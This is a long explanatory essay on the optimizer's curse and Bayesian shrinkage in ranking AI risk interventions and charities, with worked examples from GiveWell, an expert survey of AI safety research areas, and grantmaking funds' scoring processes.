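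Suppose an analyst estimates that a $10 million research programme would remove 1% of the risk from AI. However likely a catastrophe is, there is good reason to doubt this figure, because if every $10 million removed 1% of the original risk, $1 billion would remove all of it. A funder might therefore have a prior mean of 0.01% for programmes of this size, with a standard deviation of a factor of about three. If such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate gets a weight of 0.2, and the posterior mean is 0.025%. The table gives the cost per present life saved, assuming that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people.

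| Chance of catastrophe | Cost per life at the estimated 1% | Cost per life after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.25 | $50 |
| 1% | $12.50 | $500 |
| 0.01% | $1,250 | $50,000 |

Shrinkage makes the programme 40 times less cost-effective in every row. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% or more, the programme still beats aid that saves a life for $1,000. But if the prior mean were 100 times lower, the programme would cost about $2,000 per life at a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the same money spent on aid would save more of the people alive today. A skeptical prior can therefore defeat the case for a particular intervention even when the risk is high.

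The chance of an AI catastrophe matters when a funder compares AI risk interventions with other causes, but not when the funder ranks those interventions against each other, because it is the same for all of them. Their ranking depends on how much of the risk each would remove, and a survey about the chance of catastrophe provides no evidence of how large that reduction would be.

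## Can estimates be corrected without a track record?

Internet companies can learn the prior and the size of the errors from past experiments, but most funders of AI risk work have to guess both. Coverage Critic's 2019 post on the optimizer's curse started a long argument about whether a correction based on such guesses is worth making.

### Christian Smith's critique

Christian Smith, who wrote the post, is not the Smith of Smith and Winkler. He worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years, and for most of that time he was mainly responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses. He accepted that Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation that has its past estimates and precise measurements of what the same projects achieved. But he thought charitable funders rarely have such data. Nobody has rigorously measured the effects of most programmes, most funders don't write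 down expected values, and some causes are too new to have past cases.

A funder without the data has to invent the prior. Christian Smith considered this a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that turns out to be more problematic than the original. Wrong-way reductions often begin with "If we had" and then name something people usually lack, in this case a well-founded prior. The result of the calculation is no better than the guess that went into it, however rigorous the calculation looks.

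When information is missing, some people treat every possibility as equally likely. Christian Smith agreed that this can work. If a friend is in a café one block away and you don't know in which direction, you can pick one at random and will walk three blocks at most. But suppose a charity wants to give out a vitamin at three times the dose that researchers have tested. The funder could assume that the benefit is equally likely to rise faster or slower than the dose, but that assumption isn't based on any knowledge of vitamins, and asking an expert would be safer.

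### Hazy probabilities

Christian Smith also argued that some uncertainty should not be expressed as a precise probability. Long experience supports the belief that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An atheist who puts the chance that an all-powerful god exists at 2% has no comparable experience, and probably couldn't explain why the figure isn't 4%. Other atheists might answer 10% or 0.001%. These are all low, but the highest is 10,000 times the lowest, which makes a large difference to an expected-value calculation.

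He called such figures "hazy probabilities". In his own example, he might first put the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a brain) in his lifetime at 1 in 10,000, then at 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000. Even that compromise depends on how he combines the first two figures. If they are equally credible, their average is about 1 in 200, five times as high.

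Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, had argued that people must turn all their uncertainty into probabilities in order to act, but Christian Smith disagreed. In the forum discussion of Coverage Critic's post, a commenter defended probabilities by arguing that they can differ in robustness, meaning how much new evidence changes them. Suppose two analysts both give a 2% chance of success. One has seen 20 successes in 1,000 cases, and the other has a vague belief worth about as much evidence as seeing one success in 50 cases. If they then see one success in ten new cases, the first analyst moves to 2.1% and the second to 3.3%. Probability theory can therefore represent how vague a belief is, but the second analyst still has to decide how much evidence the belief is worth, and Smith doubted that people can do this reliably.

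He was more optimistic about questions that resemble past ones. He admired Philip Tetlock's research, which found that some people predict geopolitical events well, but he expected less success with questions such as whether quantum computers will take off within 50 years. Estimates of AI risk interventions involve both fairly familiar questions, such as whether a legislature will pass a bill this year, and unfamiliar ones, such as whether the resulting law would prevent a catastrophe.

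### Several models instead of one

Christian Smith offered no formula to replace Bayesian correction, but he suggested preferring options that look good under several models, surveying experts who think in different ways, and funding some projects with quick, measurable results to find out which models work. He also recommended preparing society to handle problems nobody can predict.

Mosquito nets do well by this standard, because trials, national malaria trends and separate evidence for each step from the insecticide to the fall in cases all suggest that they work. The case for deworming children with light infections is weaker, because it extrapolates from one unusual study in a place with much heavier infections. Christian Smith thought that a funder who surveyed experts about deworming would probably choose another health programme.

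One commenter objected that a funder who counts how many models favour an option is still selecting. Suppose 30 interventions are equally good, and each of five models has an independent 50% chance of favouring any one of them. There is a 61% chance that at least one intervention will be favoured by all five, and the funder would mistake this chance agreement for robustness.

Averaging several models still reduces the problem. With five models whose errors are independent and equally large, the expected disappointment from choosing the best of 30 equally good options falls from 2.04 standard deviations of a single model's error to 0.91. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 1.58. Models of AI risk interventions probably share errors, since the people who build them read the same arguments.

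The same commenter asked what advice would help a funder who picks the highest estimate but not someone who evaluates projects chosen at random. Using more models would help both, so that advice seemed to have little to do with the optimizer's curse. Christian Smith answered that extra models are more valuable when the curse is likely to be severe. That seems right, because errors average out for the person who chooses at random but not for the funder. However, the funder still has no figure for how far to lower the estimates.

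Christian Smith also pointed to venture capitalists, who make very uncertain investments and, as far as he knew, rarely use Bayesian calculations. The commenter, who had interned at a small venture capital firm, replied that such firms do use numerical estimates, though cruder ones than charity evaluators use, and don't seem to correct for the curse. Venture capitalists see which companies succeed, so they can learn whose judgement to trust. Their success is therefore weak evidence for relying on judgement in a field where nobody sees the results.

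### Is a rough prior better than none?

The commenter thought that specifying a prior is better than not doing so, even when the prior is hard to defend. In the normal model, this is true when the funder's weight, w′, is closer to the correct weight, w, than 1 is. By the earlier formula for a wrong prior, the average error in the prediction for the top intervention is proportional to the difference between w′ and w. Without shrinkage, the weight is 1, so the error is proportional to 1 − w.

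If the errors vary at least as much as the true values (w ≤ 0.5), estimates shrunk by any amount are at least as accurate on average as the raw ones. If w is 0.8, shrinkage helps as long as w′ is above 0.6. A rough prior is therefore most useful when the estimates are poor, as they usually are for AI risk interventions. This result doesn't hold if the prior mean is badly wrong.

In the earlier example with nine coins, a vague prior led to a choice worse than chance. But a person with no prior would make the same choice, because the raw estimate for an unfamiliar coin that lands heads twice is 100%. The vague prior lowers that estimate to 75%, which is closer to the true 50% but not low enough to change the choice.

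### Choosing without a prior

Another of the commenter's questions was how anyone could adjust for the curse without using probabilities. Ben-Haim's info-gap method is one possible answer. The funder looks for the intervention whose estimate could be most wrong before its value became unacceptable:

1. The funder sets a minimum acceptable value, q.
2. For each intervention, an analyst supplies an estimate, v, and a scale, s, for the size of its error. Nobody has to say how likely an error of any size is.
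3. The intervention's robustness is (v − q)/s, or zero if that is negative.
4. The funder chooses the intervention with the highest robustness.

The table applies this to the reporting rule, interpretability programme and treaty campaign from the earlier example. Their estimates were 4, 6 and 12. The standard deviations of their errors were 1, 2 and 8, and these can serve as the scales.

| Minimum acceptable value | Reporting rule | Interpretability programme | Treaty campaign |
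|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.0** | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | **1.5** | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | **0.9** |

The rule ranks first if the minimum is below 2, the programme if it is between 2 and 4, and the campaign if it is above 4. A funder may find it easier to set a minimum than a prior, for example by using the value of the next best way to spend the money. But a funder who can't set a minimum gets no answer, and a small change in the minimum can change the choice.

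Ben-Haim proves that, under certain conditions, the most robust option is also the one most likely to reach the minimum. This holds, for instance, if the possible true values of each option follow a normal distribution whose mean is the estimate and whose standard deviation is proportional to s. The optimizer's curse is a reason to doubt that the mean equals the estimate. With the earlier prior (mean 1, standard deviation 2), the campaign's posterior mean was 1.6, far below its estimate of 12. The campaign is more robust than the programme at a minimum of 5, but under this prior its chance of being worth at least that much is about 4%, compared with 14% for the programme. If all the estimates have the same error scale, the method selects the highest one without correcting it.

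Another commenter suggested a method based on imprecise probabilities, in which the funder uses a set of probability distributions instead of one. The funder calculates each option's expected value under every distribution and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. With prior standard deviations of 2, 6 and 10, the lowest posterior means are 3.4 for the rule, 3.5 for the programme and 1.6 for the campaign, so the funder chooses the programme.

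This choice relies entirely on the most pessimistic prior. A funder who doesn't want to give that prior so much weight can still reject the rule, since the programme beats it under all three priors, but can't decide between the programme and the campaign. The method settles fewer decisions as the funder admits more doubt. If the funder adds a fourth prior, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the rule narrowly beats the programme under it. No option can then be ruled out, and choosing by each option's lowest figure now favours the rule.

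### The VillageReach estimates

VillageReach, a charity that improved the delivery of vaccines and other supplies to clinics in Mozambique, shows how an estimate can change as an evaluator learns more. It was GiveWell's top-rated charity from July 2009 to November 2011 and received over $2 million from GiveWell's donors.

| Date | Estimate | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| By 2009 | VillageReach's figure for its own pilot project | Under $200 |
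| 2009 | GiveWell's "conservative" figure for VillageReach | $545 |
| Around the start of 2012 | GiveWell's figure for its next top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation | About $1,600 |
| End of 2012 | GiveWell's revised figure for the Against Malaria Foundation | $2,300 |

VillageReach's prospects worsened after 2009. Other funders failed to pay the health workers who ran the programme, and vaccine deliveries stopped for several months in 2011. By 2012 the charity expected its costs to be roughly twice the original figure and planned to work in four provinces instead of eight. If the benefits had stayed the same, doubling the cost would have raised the estimate from $545 to about $1,090 per life saved.

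The benefits had also become less certain. GiveWell had credited VillageReach with a rise in vaccination in Cabo Delgado, the province where it ran its pilot. But vaccination also rose sharply in neighbouring Niassa, where VillageReach didn't work. Foreign donors had been contributing to general health funds, and both provinces may have spent their shares on vaccination, though GiveWell couldn't confirm this. GiveWell had also relied on a chart in which clinics almost stopped running out of vaccines in 2006. When it obtained the raw data, it found that much of it was missing for nearly half of that year.

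GiveWell still thought VillageReach might have caused the improvement, but it concluded that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, had been the better choice. It estimated that the nets cost about $1,600 per child's life saved, so it probably came to believe that VillageReach's cost per life saved was at least three times the $545 figure.

The whole series rises more than elevenfold, but it can't be used to measure the optimizer's curse because it switches from one charity to another. It shows that a figure described as conservative can still be too high.

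### GiveWell's reply to its critics

GiveWell later held a contest for criticism of its work. One winner, Noah Haber, argued that the programmes above its funding bar would be those whose uncertain inputs happened to be favourable. Haber recommended giving every input a probability distribution, simulating many combinations, and basing decisions on a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. Other entrants, including Alex Bates and Hannah Rokebrand, argued that ranges would show how uncertain the estimates were and which inputs needed more research.

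In its December 2023 response, GiveWell defended its practice of adjusting the inputs instead. For example, one study found that deworming children raises their adult income by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of this effect, because nobody has replicated the result and the effects on schooling seem too small to explain it. It accepts the trial results for seasonal malaria medicine almost unchanged, because several good trials agree. It also checks charities' reported costs against other sources.

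If the inputs already reflect GiveWell's doubts, using the 20th percentile would count those doubts twice. The penalty could be large, since GiveWell's best guess was that a net campaign in Uganda was 18 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, but the 25th percentile was only 7 times. Adam Salisbury, who wrote the response, also argued that people can judge a single input, such as the effect of deworming on income, more easily than they can judge whether a programme's overall cost-effectiveness is plausible.

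This approach is mathematically sound if the inputs are independent and each adjusted figure is a correct posterior mean. The product of those figures is then the posterior mean of the whole estimate and needs no further correction. The approach fails if analysts leave some inputs unadjusted or leave something out of the model.

GiveWell found two inputs that it had not adjusted enough. One was mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. In many countries, the share of mosquitoes killed ranged from 0% to 100% between tests, but GiveWell simply averaged each country's results. It therefore reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59% in Chad and only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, which may have directed money away from Chad. The other input was the share of children's diarrhoea deaths caused by rotavirus. GiveWell's data implied a share of 2% in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in the Nigerian state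 of Bauchi, even though a trial in India had found that the rotavirus vaccine reduced severe gastroenteritis by 54%.

GiveWell's staff also searched their models for mistakes. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, they had underestimated how many people would get nets without the campaigns, and correcting this lowered estimated cost-effectiveness by 20–25%. Being more sceptical about the trial results would not have revealed this error. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* also described the assumptions about insecticide resistance as outdated.

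GiveWell acknowledged that it doesn't know whether its adjustments are right, or whether Haber's method would work better, because it can't observe the true values. It has since published more ranges. In GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation*, the best guess for Guinea is that supplements reduce child mortality by 6%, and the middle half of the range runs from 1% to 9%. Varying only that estimate from 1% to 9% moves the programme from 2 to 17 times as cost-effective as cash.

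### Comparing estimates with later results

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it later believed had happened. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) presents the first two, and GiveWell staff discussed two more programmes and a third health grant in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026).

| Grant | Original expectation | Later finding |
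|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: cash for vaccinating children in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths prevented | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths prevented | 450 |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About half of people using them | About a sixth |
| Against Malaria Foundation: nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | – | About as cost-effective as expected |
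| Results for Development: advice on treating pneumonia in Tanzania | – | Effect hard to determine |

Some estimates were wrong by a factor of two to five, but these results don't show that GiveWell's estimates are too high overall. The first two grants together prevented an estimated 8,350 deaths, compared with the 6,500 expected. Five grants are too few to measure a bias, and GiveWell didn't choose the first two at random.

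The later findings are also partly estimates. The figure for New Incentives rose mainly because the cost per child fell from about $40 to $20, and no new trial measured how many deaths the programme prevented. The independent surveys of the chlorine dispensers were a stronger check. They showed that the charity's own monitoring had greatly overstated how many people used the dispensers.

GiveWell has a larger record of forecasts about specific events. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) analysed 198 forecasts with known outcomes, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that staff considered 10–20% likely had an average forecast of 17% but happened 25% of the time. In general, the forecasts were slightly too low for unlikely events and slightly too high for likely ones, so GiveWell could use this track record to improve them by shrinking them toward the middle.

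Some forecasts were harder to check. In January 2022, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate the chlorine dispensers to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash. It did not make a new estimate by that date because it had too little new data.

Comparing two funders' estimates is easier than waiting for results, but less informative. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, found in 2025 that its estimates for a set of GiveWell's grants averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's. The estimates agree partly by coincidence, because GiveWell is more sceptical of evidence but counts some indirect benefits that Coefficient Giving leaves out. Both funders could also be wrong in the same direction.

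### Reference classes for AI risk interventions

A funder of AI risk work could draw a prior from social programmes, research grants, advocacy campaigns or earlier AI safety projects. Social programmes have the best measurements, and GiveWell's lookbacks give a rough idea of how wrong careful estimates can be. GiveWell's largest error, a factor of five, was for a programme that had been tested in trials, so errors in estimates for AI risk interventions are probably larger.

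Research grants are harder to score. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that set out to improve the statistics of complex medical trials. The team made its method about ten million times more efficient, then switched to AI safety after the release of GPT-4. An evaluator could count this as an abandoned project, a technical success or a contribution to AI safety, and a prior based on many such grants would depend on how the evaluator classified them.

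A different problem with advocacy is that it can get credit for changes a government was already making. GiveWell gave $13 million for advising Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities that stocked the right medicine rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government was already working toward this. Stocks of other medicines grew more slowly, which is some evidence that the advice helped. GiveWell had seen the same pattern with VillageReach and other charities, which arrived when a government was becoming interested in a problem and then appeared to have caused the improvement. It called this the "government interest confounder". Groups that campaign for AI laws are also likely to be most active when legislators are already interested, so counting the laws that passed would overstate what the campaigns achieved.

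Earlier AI safety projects are the closest match. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. If evaluators rated the results of all 327, with errors as large as in the earlier empirical Bayes example, the estimated weight would probably fall between 0.13 and 0.26, compared with 0 to 0.46 for ten grants. But the fund accepted 37% of applications, so the ratings would cover only projects that had passed its selection. Also, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports about their grants.

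Coefficient Giving's staff also record whether new developments raise or lower their expectations of a grant's impact. If their expectations fall on average, the original ones were probably too high. But staff are still comparing earlier judgements with later ones, and a grant can meet all its objectives without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

Records like these can correct only part of an estimate. In the earlier example with five guesses, past projects might show how often such projects succeed and what they cost. If that removed all the error from those two guesses, the typical error in the whole estimate would fall from a factor of 13 to a factor of 7. The intervention with the highest estimate among ten equally good ones would then look about 22 times better than it is, instead of 50. Most of the remaining error comes from guesses about how likely a catastrophe is, what would cause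 it and how much of the problem a successful project would remove, and no record of past grants measures those.

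## How should funders and researchers rank AI risk interventions?

People who rank AI risk interventions today mostly average scores from experts or grantmakers. The optimizer's curse is a reason to change this practice in several ways, most of which don't require a record of past results.

### An expert survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked areas of technical research on making AI systems reliable and secure. They listed 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, of whom 53 did so. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on two questions:

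- importance: whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses
- tractability: whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score of up to 25. They dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question and ranked the other 76 by this score, without adjusting for how many people had rated each one. The highest score was 21.25, for forecasting which capabilities will emerge as models grow, and the lowest was 4.67, for studying the mathematics of how neural networks are optimised.

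The three highest-ranked areas and the three lowest-ranked all rest on three or four ratings per question. Chance would tend to produce this pattern, because an average of few ratings varies more than an average of many. All three experts who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. The area in sixth place, detecting capabilities that models hide or that nobody has measured, had 16 ratings.

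A new restaurant with three reviews has the same problem, and BeerAdvocate's formula can correct it. The published variances suggest that ratings of the same area typically have a variance of about one. In that case, chance differences between raters account for about 5 of the 13 units of variance in the promise scores, and the formula should start every area with about 3.4 ratings (its m) at the average promise score of 13.7.

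| Area | Ratings | Published score | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities | 3–4 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| Evaluations of deception and persuasion | 4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 19.7 | **18.0** |
| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 16 | 18.6 | 17.7 |

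Oversight of AI agents moves from fourth place to first and stays there for any m between about 1.8 and 6.5. The correction accounts only for the small number of raters. If people overrate the area they work in, the average rating from nine of them will still be too high. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous, and they advised readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

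The ranking also depends on the budget in the second question. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, which put it in 44th place. A government with much more than $10 million to spend might rank it far higher. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), which summarises a paper written with the think tank RAND, lists the most important priorities and the most cost-effective ones separately. The most cost-effective are shared resources, assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents, while the most important tend to need government action or deep research. A funder deciding where to spend the next dollar needs the cost-effective list.

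### How funders compare grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes a scoring rule in which one manager investigates a proposal and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may then add scores. The fund approves the proposal if the average exceeds a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes nearly the same rule, with a threshold of between 2.5 and 3. The other managers can read the first manager's assessment before they score the proposal. Overrated proposals are more likely to pass any threshold, and this rule does not correct for that.

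The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method. For every applicant, each of its evaluators, called recommenders, enters a function that estimates how much good each additional dollar would do. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money to whatever they value most, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained for an earlier round. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that 12 recommenders in three groups recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025. They adjusted their functions as they discussed the applications.

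The main group recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, while another group recommended about $1 million. The gap overstates how much the groups disagreed, because once one recommender has funded an organisation, further money is worth less to the others. But an applicant can still get a large grant that only a few recommenders strongly support. If six recommenders make independent, unbiased estimates of a proposal, the highest will be too high by 1.27 standard deviations on average. The fund reduces this problem by allocating some money, $3.6 million in 2025 or about a tenth of the total, according to the average of all the recommenders' functions.

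In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation about it. The post explains why speed matters but not how staff compare grants.

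*GiveWell for AI safety lessons learned in a week* describes an attempt to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health, which ended without a ranking. The writer spent about 20 hours on more than 50 nonprofits. Restricting the list to one kind of work, and then to organisations that were asking for donations, left six, and the writer couldn't say which was best. Narrowing the list this way is fairly safe, because whether an organisation is asking for donations has little to do with errors in estimating its value.

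The same post raises the worry that a project large funders have turned down may not be worth funding. A small donor who sees mostly rejected projects should use a lower prior mean than a funder who sees every application. How much lower depends on why the projects lack money, since some may never have applied to large funders.

### Keeping a full record

A funder should keep the estimates for every option considered, including those rejected at a glance. Shrinkage depends on the average and spread of the whole list, and using only the highest estimates distorts both. Suppose 200 proposals have true values with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the estimation errors also have a standard deviation of one. The ten highest estimates will average about 2.9, but the true values of those proposals will average about half that. If the funder has kept only these ten estimates and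 uses their average as the prior mean, shrinkage will move them toward 2.9, and their average will still be about twice the true average.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round shows that funders can drop many options early. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender describes having an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each from 0 to 4. The organisation that runs the fund replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals. If those later opinions repeat the first impressions, the funder should expect as much disappointment as if it had chosen among all 200 proposals, not just 50. The quick scores are worth saving because a funder can later re-estimate a few of the rejected proposals and check how informative the first impressions were.

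Each estimate also needs a statement of its uncertainty, because its weight depends on how uncertain it is. A single score from −5 to +5 doesn't show this, but grantmakers could also give a range. Experts answered more demanding questions for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, estimating how likely each risk was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity.

When only a few evaluators score an intervention, the spread of their scores is a poor guide to the size of the error. The three experts who scored the top research area all gave it a 5 for importance, but a fourth might have given it a 3. The funder should instead estimate the error from how much evaluators disagree across the whole list, as in the correction to the survey.

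Once the funder has a measure of each estimate's reliability, they can shrink the estimates and rank the interventions by the results. A funder who is unsure of the prior can repeat the ranking with a narrower prior and a wider one to see whether the leading intervention changes, as it did for the treaty campaign.

### Independent re-estimation

A second team can check the highest few estimates. In the next example, the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and the error in each estimate also has a standard deviation of 2. The first team's three highest estimates are 7, 6 and 5. The second team estimates the same projects without seeing those figures.

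| Project | First estimate | Posterior mean | Second estimate | Average estimate | New posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | **3.5** | 1 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| B | 6 | 3.0 | 5 | 5.5 | **3.7** |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

A single estimate gets a weight of one half, and the average of two gets two thirds. Project B overtakes project A. All three second estimates are lower than the first ones, but this is regression to the mean and doesn't show that the second team has stricter standards.

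This result depends on the second team not knowing the first scores. If it knows them and moves its own estimates three quarters of the way toward them, it reports 5.5 for project A instead of 1, and 5.75 for B instead of 5. A funder who treats these estimates as independent and averages them with the first scores gets 6.25 for A and 5.9 for B, and still ranks A first. The second team has added little information, but the funder is now more confident in the wrong project.

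The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund could largely avoid this by asking the other managers to write down their own scores before they read the first manager's. The other managers would still need the facts the first one gathered, so some errors would carry over. For example, if the first manager never called a critic of the project, the others won't know what the critic would have said. The second team should therefore collect some of its own evidence. Even then, both teams may share assumptions about AI, and re-estimation can't remove errors that come from those assumptions.

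Funders can calculate what a second opinion is worth. After the first round in the example, project A leads project B by half a unit. If the second team re-estimates both, project B has a 33% chance of overtaking project A. The option to switch raises the expected value of the grant by about 7%, from 3.5 units to about 3.75. If value is proportional to money, re-estimation is worth about $700,000 for a $10 million grant and about $3,600 for a $50,000 one.

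According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and vet projects for them. Coefficient Giving also says staff time is the main limit on its impact. This shortage favours re-estimating large grants that have close rivals and skipping small grants and clear winners. Even when a decision takes only 12 days, one person could spend a few of them re-estimating.

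### Harms the scores leave out

The second team should also look for ways each leading project could increase the risk, since selection favours projects whose harms the first team missed. The survey's scale could not record such harms. A respondent who thought that an area of research would make AI more dangerous could give it a 1 for importance, the same as for an area that would achieve nothing. One respondent worried that forecasting new capabilities, the top-ranked area, could lead to advances in AI that would offset its safety benefits, but this concern affected the score only if the respondent also gave the area a low rating.

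A scale that goes down to −5 lets managers record harm, but averaging their scores can hide it. If three managers score a proposal 5, 5 and −1, the average is 3, the same as if all three had given it a 3, and the proposal passes a threshold of 2.9. The manager who gave it −1 may be wrong, or may be the only one who has noticed a serious danger. The funder should ask for that manager's reason before averaging, so that the other two can check it.

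### Ties

Small differences between estimates are weak evidence of which option is better. If the survey's ratings have the variance assumed earlier, the standard error is about 2.8 for the first area's score and about 1.7 for the fourth's. The gap between the two scores is 1.55, about half its own standard error of 3.3. In the example with two teams, project A's first estimate was one unit higher than project B's, but A had only a 60% chance of being the better project.

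Funders and researchers can reasonably treat options as tied if the gap between them is smaller than its standard error. A funder can then choose the project that is cheaper to evaluate or easier to stop, and a researcher can choose the one that suits their skills. If nothing else separates the options, the one with the higher posterior mean is still the better choice, but the funder loses little by picking the other. Choosing between A and B by a coin toss would lose 0.25 units on average.

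*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), a guide for new grantmakers, gives another reason not to spend long on close calls. It measures projects against a funder's bar, the value of the best alternative use of the money. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to a new one that is ten times as good gains $9 million of value. Moving it to a project at 1.5 times the bar gains only $500,000. The guide concludes that grantmakers should focus on finding or creating outstanding projects.

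The conclusion assumes that the grantmaker can recognise a project ten times as good as the bar, and the curse inflates this kind of estimate. Suppose the prior mean is at the bar, with a standard deviation of a factor of about three, and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten. By the log-normal formula, a project estimated at ten times the bar has a posterior mean of 1.6 times the bar, and one estimated at 1.5 times has a posterior mean of 1.08. The first project's gain over the bar falls from 18 times the second's to seven times. If the second project's estimate is much more reliable, typically wrong by a factor of less than two, the ratio falls to about 1.5. Searching for exceptional projects is still worth more in this example, but careful work on ordinary ones is worth nearly as much.

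### Spreading the money

The optimizer's curse is not by itself a reason to divide money among several interventions, even though nobody can be sure which is best. If project A has a posterior mean of 3.5 units per million dollars and project B has 3.0, and these figures stay the same however much each project gets, an even split has an expected value of 3.25 units per million dollars. Every dollar moved from project A to project B lowers the expected total. Splitting does make the result less variable, which matters to a funder who dislikes risk.

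Diminishing returns do favour splitting. If a project has already hired the best people available, another million dollars will achieve less than the first million did. This would be true even if the funder knew every value exactly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accounts for diminishing returns by asking recommenders for the value of each additional dollar, but the answers can be crude. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes one recommender whose answers initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million.

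The curse affects the split of funding indirectly, because shrinkage brings the estimates closer together. Suppose that what a project achieves grows with the square root of its funding, so that four times the money achieves twice as much. The best split then gives each project money in proportion to the square of its value at a given level of funding. If an analyst estimates this value at 10 for one project and 4 for another, the first should get 86% of the money. With a prior mean of 2 and a weight of one quarter on the estimates, the posterior means are 4 and 2.5, and the first project's share falls to 72%.

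A similar argument applies to views about when transformative AI will arrive. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. If the first $100 million spent on preparing for an early arrival achieves much more than the next $100 million, it makes sense to prepare for a late arrival too. If returns didn't diminish, a funder who cared only about expected value would put everything into whichever plan had the higher posterior mean.

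### The value of trials

The strongest objection to shrinking uncertain estimates is that it can deprive new ideas of funding. Nobody has much evidence about a new research agenda, so its estimate is rough and shrinks a lot. Funders choose an established programme instead, and nobody then collects the evidence that would have made the new agenda's estimate more reliable. If every funder followed the same rule, the field would keep funding what it already understood. O'Brien and colleagues worry about a version of this problem, in which the best-known laboratories and currently popular approaches crowd out better work.

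The objection is right about one-off rankings, because the posterior mean measures what a project is worth if the funder has to commit now and can't revise the decision. But many funders can start with a small grant and then stop or expand it. Uncertainty then adds value, because the funder can expand the project if it turns out well and lose only the small grant if it doesn't.

Suppose a funder has $10 million. An established programme is worth 3 units per million dollars, and everyone is confident of this. A new idea has a 20% chance of being worth 10 units per million and an 80% chance of being worth nothing, so its posterior mean is 2. The funder can spend all the money on one option, or give the new idea $1 million first and put the other $9 million into whichever then looks better.

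| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Everything to the established programme | 30 |
| Everything to the new idea | 20 |
| Trial that always gives the right answer | 41.6 |
| Trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time | 34.8 |
| Trial that gives the right answer 60% of the time | 29 |

The trial loses one unit on average, because the first $1 million would have achieved 3 units in the established programme and achieves an average of 2 in the new idea. If the trial is always accurate, there is a 20% chance that the other $9 million will achieve 7 extra units per million, an expected gain of 12.6 units. The new idea is therefore the better choice for the first grant, although its posterior mean is lower.

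This advantage comes from uncertainty about the new idea's value. If the idea were certain to be worth 2 units per million, a trial would be pointless. A funder could therefore rank projects for large commitments by their posterior means, and separately rank projects for trials by their chance of turning out much better than the current leader.

Estimates based on a good trial result also need to be shrunk. In the 80% version, a favourable result raises the chance that the new idea works from 20% to only 50%, so its posterior mean is 5 units per million, not 10. A funder who ran ten such trials would expect about three favourable results, and only half of those to be right.

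A small donor with no money left to expand a project gains nothing directly from a trial, but larger funders may learn from it. *GiveWell for AI safety lessons learned in a week* points out that the platform Manifund gave the research organisation Timaeus a start-up grant several months before Open Philanthropy funded it. Researchers can also run trials with their own time, for example by spending two weeks on a new method before committing a year to it.

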